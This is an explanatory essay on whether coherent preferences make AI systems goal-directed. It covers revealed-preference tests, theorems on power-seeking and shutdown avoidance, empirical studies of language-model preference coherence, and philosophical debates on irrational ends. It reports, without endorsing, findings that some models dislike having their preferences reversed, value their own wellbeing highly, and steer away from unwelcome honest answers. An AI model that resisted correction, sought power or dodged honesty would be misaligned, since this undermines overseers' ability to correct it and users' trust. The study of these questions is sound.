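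For example, an AI assistant might have 8 dollars a day to spend on apples and bread for a household.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $10 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $10 |

On each day the other day's basket was too expensive, so neither basket is revealed preferred to the other and the assistant passes the test. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function explains its purchases. Here are two that do, where a is the number of apples and b the number of loaves:

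V = the smaller of a + 2b + 2 and 2a + b

W = the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b + 2

On Monday the budget limits a + 2b to at most 8, so V can't exceed 10, and the basket of 4 apples and 2 loaves reaches 10. On Tuesday 2a + b can be at most 8, so V can't exceed 8, and the basket of 2 apples and 4 loaves reaches 8. An assistant that maximises V could therefore have bought these baskets. The same reasoning works for W, which has a maximum of 8 on Monday and 10 on Tuesday.

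But V ranks Monday's basket above Tuesday's, and W ranks it below. If someone offered the assistant either basket for free, we could not predict from its record which it would take. V and W are only two of many possibilities. Afriat's method gives each basket a utility number and checks a set of inequalities. If an extra dollar is worth one unit of utility on both days, the number for Monday's basket can be anywhere from 2 above Tuesday's to 2 below it.

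More purchases would narrow the range, and some would fail the test. Suppose the assistant had bought 2 apples and 3 loaves on Monday, and 3 apples and 2 loaves on Tuesday. Each basket cost 8 dollars when the assistant bought it, but the other basket would have cost only 7 that day. Each basket is revealed preferred to the other, so no utility function that rises with apples and bread can explain both purchases. Economists measure the size of such a failure by shrinking the budgets on paper until the conflict disappears. Here that happens at 7 dollars, or 0.875 of the real budget. Andrews suggests subtracting this figure from 1 and using the result, 0.125, as a penalty when evaluating or training an AI.

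This method is attractive because nobody has to tell the AI which answers are right. Because the theorem holds in both directions, an AI that passes can't fail any further test of the same kind of rationality on the same choices. But Andrews stresses that coherence is not enough for good behaviour. The method also extends to choices under uncertainty, where passing means that some set of beliefs and some utility function together explain what the AI does. Both the beliefs and the utility function could still be terrible.

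The test also depends on the tester's decisions about which differences matter, like the ones Maurice raised. If the assistant could care about what day it is, or about which basket it was turning down, even its inconsistent purchases would pass. Andrews makes some of these decisions explicitly, and the resulting rules are sensible. An AI that answers differently when a problem is reworded counts as inconsistent, so one that gave the usual answers to the disease problem would fail. But the tester gives the AI a fixed role for each batch of questions, because it is not clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

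### Does coherence make some behaviour more likely?

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but thinks it is a mistake to conclude that coherence has no effect on behaviour. Shah's proof shows that coherence does not rule out any behaviour, but coherence might still make some behaviour much more likely than the rest.

Grace also points out that a utility function an observer makes up need not match what is going on inside the agent. Imagine a couple sitting in a parked car, enjoying a chat. In another parked car, a couple are arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither will let the other drive. The cars look the same from outside, but the first couple will probably stay, while the second will probably settle their argument and drive off.

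An AI could be like the second car. In one of Grace's examples, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It then upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that includes morning classes, and finally saves a dollar a week by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars a week for a membership with classes they can't attend. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it really wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these aims differently each time it compares two deals, it has a reason to change by its own standards. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a more consistent rival might take its customers.

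Grace expects such changes to make an AI more goal-directed in the everyday sense, because an agent that works for something one day and against it the next achieves less than one that sticks to one aim. A company that goes through three chief executives with different plans will waste a lot of effort starting and cancelling projects, even if none of the executives is trying to thwart the others.

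This argument relies on Grace's assumption that AI systems will begin with fairly normal concerns, such as money, points or clicks. Since reform usually changes preferences only a little, few of these systems will end up like the twitching robot. But then the prediction that they will pursue money or clicks comes mostly from assuming that they wanted those things already. Coherence would give an AI no reason to change preferences that were odd but consistent. Grace's example is an AI that values red balls more highly on Tuesdays, though its makers might want to correct this.

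As Grace notes, hundreds of thousands of years of pressure toward coherence have not made humans coherent, although designers can sometimes achieve things faster than evolution did. If an AI has nothing like preferences, the coherence argument may not apply to it at all.

### Power and the range of possible goals

Another way to get predictions from coherence is to ask what is useful for most goals. If money, computing power and survival are useful for almost any goal, an agent with an unknown goal will probably seek them. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin gives the argument two premises, that agents have an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes their goals and that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin replies that the argument depends on what it means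 to "promote" a goal, and argues that neither of two philosophical accounts of promotion supports the alarming conclusion that agents with almost any goal have a reason to acquire such resources.

Mathematical work on the subject identifies the best action for each possible goal, then counts how many goals each action is best for. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the best-known results of this kind. It fixes an environment with a finite number of states, assigns a reward to each state, and then varies the rewards.

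Suppose a robot must turn left or right. If it turns left, it shuts down for good. If it turns right, it can go to a workshop or a library and stay there. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so all that matters is where it ends up. There are six ways to assign any three different rewards, such as 0, 1 and 5, to shutdown, the workshop and the library. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so turning right is best in the other four.

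A robot that turned at random would shut itself down half the time. A robot that maximised its reward, with its goal picked at random from these six, would do so only a third of the time. With a hundred rooms to the right instead of two, it would do so 1 time in 101. Coherence can therefore be evidence about behaviour, if we also know what the goals are about and how likely each one is.

The general theorem relies on the same kind of swap. If the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, exchanging the rewards of the matching states turns every set of rewards that favours left into one that favours right. The sets that favour left can therefore never be the majority.

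Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across possible goals. If each outcome's reward is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the expected reward is 1/2 for an agent with one available outcome and 2/3 for an agent that can choose the better of two. By this measure, survival usually gives an agent more power than shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other board arrangements. Surviving is therefore best under most ways of rewarding these arrangements, although very few of those ways resemble the game's normal scoring.

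But "most" here means most of the ways of rearranging a set of rewards, with each arrangement counted as one goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be likelier to specify some of these goals than others. Developers usually try to specify good ones. The theorems also concern agents that act optimally in a finite environment they can fully observe, and advanced AI systems rarely act optimally in complicated environments. Even for optimal agents, seeking power is a detour for most goals in some environments.

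The result also depends on attaching rewards to states rather than histories. Suppose the robot's controller sends a signal, left or right, every second for ten seconds, even if shutdown has disconnected its motors. If its goal can be any ranking of the possible signal sequences, neither direction is the best first signal for more goals than the other, because 512 sequences begin with left and 512 with right. Allowing goals to rank whole histories, which Shah's proof relies on, therefore also removes the tendency to avoid shutdown.

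Tarsney makes weaker assumptions. His agents care about final outcomes, and he draws their utility functions at random from any distribution that meets three conditions. Every outcome is as likely as any other to have a given utility, no range of utility functions is impossible, and the agent is practically certain to prefer some outcomes to others. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about.

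If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would run a small risk to get it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a surviving agent could generally get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. But most real choices mean giving up some possibilities to get others, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives more power.

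Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two powers. It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or it can favour one outcome, giving it a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. An agent that is easy to please gives utility 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth, while one that is hard to please gives utility 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest.

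| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility if easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Expected utility if hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to rule out the one outcome it dislikes, while an agent that is hard to please wants to favour the one outcome it likes. Both kinds are compatible, or very nearly compatible, with Tarsney's three conditions. To predict which power a random agent will choose, we need to know which kind is more common. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can avoid this problem.

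The exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If an agent can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, it hardly matters whether it is easy or hard to please. Such power would tempt almost any expected utility maximiser, unless it had to give up a great deal to get it or its prospects were already very good. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, and training might give them values that make them reluctant to seek power. He also thinks the prediction is much weaker if future AI systems live in a world like ours, where nobody can hope for absolute power. In such a world, seeking power is risky and means giving up other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life, so we would need to know an agent's goals to predict whether it would try.

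## Do today's AI models have coherent preferences, and for what?

If we need to know an AI's goals to predict what it will do, the obvious way to learn them is to offer it choices and see what it picks. Researchers have done this with dozens of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picks one, so it may answer the same question differently when asked again. Anyone testing its preferences therefore has to decide how much variation is compatible with the preferences being coherent.

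### Fitting utilities to a chatbot's answers

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each question described two events, and the model had to choose the one it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the events in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each event.

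They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Their method assumes that the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x), and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time.

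This method can fit utilities to any set of answers, so the test is how well those utilities predict answers left out of the fitting. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also had fewer circular preferences. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. These models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

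Some of the preferences that emerged were objectionable. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people, N, and fitted a utility curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, for each country. They then found the numbers at which two countries' curves reach the same utility. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright.

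If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a. A gap of 1.15 between the two values of b gives a rate of about 10 if a is 0.5, but only about 3 if a is 1. A high rate, such as ten, can therefore mean that the model strongly favours one nationality, or that it gives little weight to how many people live. Both would be bad traits in a system that helps to allocate aid, but they don't violate the axioms.

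### Does a better version of an option win more often?

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubted that a good fit to a fixed list of outcomes shows that a model has coherent values. Someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. If they prefer the improved A to A, and A to B, but B to the improved A, their preferences are circular.

To test this, the researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had an AI model write three worse and three better versions of each. They call the result a ladder. In an example from MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, a set of slides about the study, the original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. On the bottom step the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and on the top step they are happier than they have ever been. The researchers began with 146 ladders and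 kept the 100 whose order passed a series of checks by another AI model.

They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, asking about each pair ten times in each order. Each ladder and fixed statement together give a curve of seven win rates, so each model has 3,000 curves. A curve passes if it never falls as the steps improve. One curve that failed came from GLM-4.5 Hybrid, which had to choose between human happiness and saving one alligator from death. It chose happiness less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

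The table shows the share of curves that passed for each of three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. "Reasoning" means the model writes out its thinking before it answers.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (full size) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but Mini did better than the full-size model both with and without it. Scores averaged 59.5% across all 16 set-ups, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%. But switching reasoning on lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these models are, and that coherence does not simply grow with capability.

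These scores are still far from random. Seven different numbers in random order would be in ascending order only once in 5,040 times. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they also picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Their choices failed to follow this order reliably only when they compared the steps with something else.

The pass mark is also strict about small drops and lenient about flat curves. A curve fails if the win rate slips from 90% to 85%, a change in one answer in 20, even though the model still picks the ladder's outcome 85% of the time and its usual choices contain no cycle. But a model that picks the alligator every time, however happy the human would be, passes with a flat curve. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves on average, so part of its high score may come from ignoring the steps.

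### Choosing tasks and then doing them

Economists distrust preferences that cost nothing to state. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment the model picked the shorter or longer version of a task, such as putting 20 or 40 words in alphabetical order. In another it picked which of two questions to answer, and in a third it picked which of two professional assignments to start. (The researchers cut the assignments off after 300 tokens, but the models did not know this would happen.)

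More capable models again had fewer circular preferences. For the questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67. Some weak models strongly favor whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, which produces cycles. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions but only −0.25 for the professional assignments, which with 13 models is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because a preference that depends on position is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable, but it means that part of the trend reflects weaker position bias in more capable models.

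A model can have cycles in fewer than 1% of triples and still fail two-fifths of its ladder curves, because the two measures count different things. Each curve involves seven steps and one fixed statement, which form 21 triples containing two steps and the statement. If 40% of a model's curves fail, each because of a single cycle, then only 0.4/21, or about 2%, of these triples are circular.

The measures also use different options. Three outcomes picked at random from a list of 500 are usually far apart in value, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, note that people's circular choices also tend to involve options they value almost equally. Their experiments concern models' guesses about a user's preferences, not the models' own preferences. They asked models what a user would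 pay for each of two flights and what price change would make the user indifferent between them. The answers did not fit any single set of dollar values, so even a model that ranks options well may be inconsistent about how much better one is than another.

Taken together, these results probably mean that today's models rank very different options fairly consistently but are often inconsistent about similar ones. The studies conflict more seriously on whether more capable models have more coherent preferences. On the ladders, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly above the full-size GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

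### How averaging can create a ranking

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as not hurting people physically, being loyal and respecting what is sacred, which gives 21 pairs of principles. Each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, for a total of 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of asking repeatedly.

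They tested each set against three standards:

- One ranking of the seven wrongs predicts the model's more likely answer in every pair. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed.
- One ranking does so, and the model gives the predicted answer with a probability of at least 90% every time. Only 8 passed.
- The model behaves as if it drew a ranking at random from some collection before each answer. Here 13 passed. A model fails, for instance, if it always judges X worse than Y and Y worse than Z but judges X worse than Z only half the time, because every ranking it could be drawing puts X above Z.

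If the more likely answer in each pair were random, a set would pass the weakest standard about once in 400 times, so these models do have some moral order. But it is fragile, since swapping the order in which the wrongs appeared changed the ranking, or the way the model failed to have one, in 26 of 30 cases. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm first of the seven wrongs in one order and sixth in the other.

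When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 of its sets, four of the five models had a clean ranking. The four rankings were almost the same, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But for three of these four models, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets.

| | Harm worse than disloyalty | Disloyalty worse than sacrilege | Harm worse than sacrilege |
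|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 55% | 65% |

In the first set, the model judges harm worse than disloyalty, disloyalty worse than sacrilege, and sacrilege worse than harm. In the second set, the cycle is reversed. The average ranks harm first, disloyalty second and sacrilege last, although the model never ranked them that way.

Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders of the options before they looked for cycles. This sensibly corrects for a bias towards the first option, but a user sees the options in only one order, so the model may be less consistent for that user than the averages suggest. Wasson and colleagues had to switch reasoning off to read the probabilities, so reasoning models might do better. Their question also asks for a moral judgement, and a model could judge one act worse than another without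 having a preference.

### What the tests build in

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) found that reasoning models comply with von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms more often than other models. Part of this result comes from the design of the tests.

To test completeness, the researchers asked each question twice, with the options in both orders, and allowed the answers "A", "B" and "Indifferent". If a model called the options incomparable, they counted a violation. This follows the axiom, but it counts a preferential gap as irrational by definition, which is one of the points in dispute. None of the permitted answers lets a model report a gap, either.

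In one of their transcripts, Qwen-3-8B had to choose between 105 dollars tomorrow and 100 dollars today. It changed direction several times in its written reasoning, wrote that the choice was hard to settle without an interest rate, and ended with "Indifferent". If it gave the same answer with the options swapped, it would pass the test. But this looks more like a failure to compare the options than a judgment that they are equally good. Raising tomorrow's sum to 106 dollars could help distinguish the two, because a truly indifferent model should then prefer to wait.

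Other researchers' measures of completeness have the same weakness. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but they allow only "A" or "B", and a model with a gap in its preferences might still pick decisively out of habit. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measures the probability that the model answers with one of the listed options rather than some other token. A model could do that every time and still have gaps everywhere. The ladders might be a better way to find gaps. If a model splits its choices evenly between a ladder's outcome and a fixed statement, and keeps doing so as the outcome improves, it probably has a gap there, though that result currently counts as a pass.

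In the tests of continuity and independence, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise their monetary gain. One question offers a choice between 20 dollars for certain and a lottery that pays 30 dollars with probability p and 10 dollars otherwise. The lottery is worth 10 + 20p dollars on average, so a model that follows the instruction should switch to it when p exceeds one half. The instruction supplies the utility function, so a model that follows it satisfies the axioms automatically. The scores therefore measure how well a model follows an instruction and does arithmetic. A model that made Allais's choices would count as irrational here even if the experimenters rejected the independence axiom, because it would have disobeyed the instruction.

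The researchers included the instruction because they needed to know which prizes the model preferred before they could construct the lotteries. They also report that reasoning models tended to maximise expected money in later experiments without the instruction. These later results are better evidence of the models' own tendencies, but the pattern may not hold in general. Buchanan and Foster offered 12 models investments with different average returns and levels of risk, and required them to answer immediately with a single token. All 12 were risk-averse, though the degree varied between companies' models.

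### Rankings that do not motivate

Preferences normally motivate effort as well as guide choices, so someone who badly wants a prize will work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this is true of seven language models.

They began by fitting utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had, for outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities or adopting various policies. These utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. They then had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

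| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Offering to save 1,000 human lives did not produce better work than offering nothing. A direct instruction to try harder improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models were capable of doing better. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference.

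If a model had saving lives as an end and believed the offer, writing a better essay would be a means to that end, but the models did not write better ones. They may not have had the end, may not have believed the offer, or may have been bad at connecting the two. Their response to harmful outcomes suggests that they noticed what the sponsor would fund, though Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that fitted utilities do not identify desires of the kind that move animals to act, so an objectionable preference is not necessarily dangerous.

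That is somewhat reassuring about the risk of a model secretly pursuing its own goal, but less so about models whose job is to make choices. If an AI decides which hospital gets a shipment of medicine, its ranking of nationalities can do harm even if the ranking doesn't motivate it. The AI only has to answer "A" or "B" as the utilities predict, which these models did about 94% of the time.

### Does more coherence bring better preferences?

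Wang and colleagues found that their models liked questions on which they could be very helpful and avoided those where an answer might cause harm. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. The researchers estimate that the models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. They call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the awkward conversation instead of flattering the user. The models also tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was boring than when it was creative.

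The models most preferred questions that invited the kind of musing they produce when left to write freely. This finding is less secure because an AI wrote those questions, while the others came from the website Quora. The models also prefer well-written questions, so they may have been responding partly to the style.

More capable and more coherent models have better values on some measures but not clearly on others, so coherence doesn't seem to reliably improve a model's values. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. They also found that larger models more strongly dislike futures in which their own preferences, especially their strongest ones, have been reversed. That could be a problem for developers who need to correct a model, although the researchers stress that they did not observe any model resisting correction. In Wang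 and colleagues' experiments, more capable models were also more averse to boring tasks, and many people want an AI because it is willing to do them.

All of these are correlations across models that differ in size, data and training, so we can't learn from them what coherence does by itself. Changing the preferences of a single model is more informative. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which AI models played Americans with profiles from census data. The training reduced the model's political bias, including on questions it had not seen. Buchanan and Foster wrote several different attitudes to risk into an open model, and its choices closely matched each target. The same form of utility function described the model every time, with a different value for how much it minded risk.

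Nothing in these experiments suggests that coherence leads models to one particular set of values. A developer who trained GPT-4o only to be more consistent might get a model that values all lives equally, or one that ranks lives of the same nationality first every time.

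## Can an ultimate goal itself be irrational?

A model that always ranked lives of one nationality first would have coherent preferences, but most people would still object to them. They might call the ranking unjust, and they might also call it irrational, because nationality is no reason to value one life more than another. Hume would have rejected the second objection.

### Hume on reason and desire

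In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reasoning can discover relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and causes and effects, but that neither kind of discovery alone moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. If he didn't care about the debt or anything else the money could do, the total wouldn't move him to act. Hume infers that reason can't oppose a desire either, since only a contrary impulse could do that. He concludes that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

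Hume also argues that passions (his word for desires and emotions) can't be contrary to reason because they can't be false. He thinks only something that can be false can be contrary to reason, and passions can't be false because, unlike beliefs, they don't represent the world. People call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a mistake or leads them to choose means that won't work, but Hume thinks the unreasonable part in both cases is the belief. Someone who wants a fruit because they expect it to taste delicious will stop wanting it when they learn that it doesn't.

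Hume's view is more radical than the view that people may want anything as long as their attitudes are coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case from John Broome in which a man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he must go through the window to escape. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until he burns to death. He has no false beliefs, so Hume has no grounds for calling him irrational. Someone who criticises only incoherence does, because the man's intention to live doesn't fit with his failure to leave. Some philosophers therefore read Hume as a sceptic about all practical reason, though others dispute this.

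Most modern Humeans hold a milder view. They accept that the man in the hotel goes wrong, but only by the standard of his own aim to live. They can also criticise an ultimate end if it gets in the way of the person's other ends. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, imagines Amelia, who wants, for its own sake, a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. Achieving it would take so much effort that she would achieve none of her other ends, and she can't stop trying while she still wants it. Those other ends give her a reason to get rid of the desire, but Hubin denies that any ultimate end is irrational in itself.

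### Can reason require means without requiring ends?

Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that the milder view is unstable. Suppose a man wants to keep his teeth and knows that he must see a dentist, but turns back at the door out of fear. Applied to him, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A requirement can guide people only if it is possible to violate it.
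2. If a person's end is simply whatever he acts on, nobody can violate the requirement to take the means to his ends. By going home, the man showed that his end was to avoid the dentist, and going home was an excellent means to that.
3. To find fault with him, we must say that his end is still to keep his teeth and that he ought to pursue it in spite of his fear.
4. The requirement to take means can't supply this "ought", because it only tells him what to do once he has an end.
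5. Anyone who thinks people ought to take the means to their ends must therefore accept a further requirement to pursue certain ends.

Korsgaard concludes in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that taking the means to one's ends cannot coherently be the only requirement of practical reason. She holds that willing an end means giving oneself a law, so the man at the dentist's door breaks his own commitment. Wallace (2001) explains that, for Korsgaard, choosing an end also commits a person to Kant's moral law.

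Hubin replies that an end can give someone reasons without having a reason behind it. He compares this with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of law. A parking regulation may be valid because a council passed it under a statute, and the statute may be valid because it meets the tests that the society accepts for identifying its laws. The rule that contains those tests is neither valid nor invalid, and people simply accept it. Similarly, Hubin thinks that saying the man has a reason to see the dentist means that going would serve something he values for its own sake, and that his valuing it is just a fact about his psychology.

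This makes the Humean view consistent, but the reasons it recognises have little authority over anyone who doesn't share the agent's values. Hubin says he would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons they have in the Humean sense. Finlay goes further in *Against All Reason?* and doubts that any requirement to take the means to one's ends holds regardless of one's desires. Such a requirement would have to be one that people could violate and that we could reasonably expect them to follow, and Finlay finds no version that meets both conditions.

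Even if Korsgaard is right that something must require ends, what requires them might not be morality. If willing an end is what gives it authority, an agent that wills making paperclips gives that end authority. To rule this out, Korsgaard needs the further premise that choosing any end commits a rational agent to the moral law. The philosopher Allan Gibbard offers the counterexample of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. Petersen (2016) finds this counterexample plausible in *Superintelligence as superethical*.

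### Reasons for wanting things

Value-based theories offer a more direct way to criticise ends. Parfit (1984) points out that when someone helps a stranger, their reason is usually that the stranger needs help, not that they want to help. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, adds that the stranger's need is also a reason to want to help. Desire-based theories exclude such reasons because they trace all reasons for action to desires.

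The two kinds of theory often lead to the same act, since most of what people want is worth having. They differ when someone strongly wants something that isn't worth having. On most desire-based theories, a stronger desire gives a stronger reason, while on value-based theories the strength of the reason depends on how much the thing is worth.

Parfit thinks that Hume overlooked this possibility because he took reasoning to be concerned only with beliefs. Parfit holds that there are also reasons for acting, and that a desire is irrational if it gives its owner no reason to act. A Humean will ask what sort of fact such a reason could be. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes two of the main answers. Realists hold that there are facts about what we have reason to do that don't depend on our deliberation. Expressivists hold that calling an act reasonable expresses a desire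 or a plan rather than describing a fact. Expressivism seems to fit better with a scientific picture of the world. But norms also govern what we ought to believe on the evidence, so anyone who finds reasons for action mysterious must explain why reasons for belief are less so.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about the pain and pleasure he will feel on any future day except a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt more, that he will feel it himself, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he cares about his pain in the normal way.

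Suppose he scores each plan by adding up the pain it would cause on days other than Tuesday and putting a minus sign in front of the total. An operation that causes 9 units of pain on Tuesday scores 0, and one that causes 1 unit on Wednesday scores −1. If he ranks lotteries by their expected score, his preferences satisfy all four axioms.

Parfit nevertheless calls them irrational, because the fact that agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. He doesn't consider it irrational to have odd preferences such as loving cold showers or hating the sound of squeaking chalk, but he objects to arbitrary lines between equally bad pains. Another of his characters cares half as much about anything more than a year away, and would rather have three weeks of pain in 13 months than two weeks in 11 months. A third gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but won't help those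 a quarter of a mile further out.

Chappell (2007), in *Examples of irrational desires*, likewise objects that the man fails to treat like cases alike, and says that a more coherent set of desires would treat Tuesdays like other days. This objection needs more than the coherence the axioms require. A pain on Tuesday and a pain on Wednesday are like cases only if the day doesn't matter, and the axioms don't settle whether it does, just as they didn't settle whether Maurice's two ways of staying at home differed.

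The philosopher Sharon Street defends the man by asking how he would live. Petersen retells her example of Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows that she will be horrified on the day and will try to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. Perhaps she seems irrational only because she is in conflict with herself. Street also imagines someone who, because of a strange evolutionary history, is untroubled by pain every Tuesday. That person has no such conflict, but Petersen observes that they are just avoiding distress, as everyone does.

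Chappell (2009) notes in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* that a change of preferences at midnight complicates the example. We can avoid this by imagining an AI that schedules hospital operations to minimise patients' pain, but ignores any pain they feel on Tuesdays. The AI feels no pain itself, and its aim is the same on Tuesday as on Monday. If that aim still seems irrational, a conflict between its preferences at different times can't be the reason.

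A Humean can reply that we dislike this aim because we care about the patients, and the AI doesn't care about them in the same way. It could follow every step of Parfit's argument, agree that Tuesday's pain is just as bad for the patients, and keep booking operations for Tuesdays. It would have made no mistake about the facts or the means to its end. Parfit's conclusion needs the premise that pain gives every agent a reason to care about it, whatever that agent wants. That premise isn't part of instrumental rationality, and a Humean doesn't have to accept it, though many people find it obvious.

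### Would a rational AI adopt good ends?

Some people try to avoid this dispute by saying we have reason to do whatever we would want if we knew the facts and thought clearly. Parfit asks them to imagine someone who owns a doomsday machine and, after such reflection, still prefers the end of the world to a scratched finger. Their theory implies that using the machine would be rational. If they reply that nobody who was thinking clearly could want this, they may be defining clear thinking to exclude the desires they consider irrational. Parfit says that if they mean the reply as a prediction, it is hard to know whether the prediction is true.

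People make the same prediction about AI when they expect a very intelligent machine to see that its goal is pointless. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and final goals can vary freely, denies that intelligence guarantees this. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, and he adds several qualifications:

- A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a very complex goal.
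- A goal may have to be connected to the way a system makes decisions before it counts as the system's own, and this may itself take some intelligence.
- A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.
- A combination can be logically possible without being practically easy to build. Developers might know how to make a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) and still not know how to give it a goal that respects human beings.

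Bostrom says that Parfit's man could be extremely good at finding ways to achieve his goals, and so very intelligent, but takes no position on whether the man is irrational. The thesis is therefore compatible with Parfit's view that some goals are irrational, and it does not support the Humean view that none are.

Suppose Parfit is right that suffering gives every agent a reason to prevent it. This truth would make an AI kind only if the AI came to believe it, the belief motivated the AI, and that motive outweighed its other goals. Bostrom gives grounds for doubting each step. An AI might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. If Hume was right about motivation, a belief about what is good motivates only agents who have a suitable desire. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough competing desire could override them.

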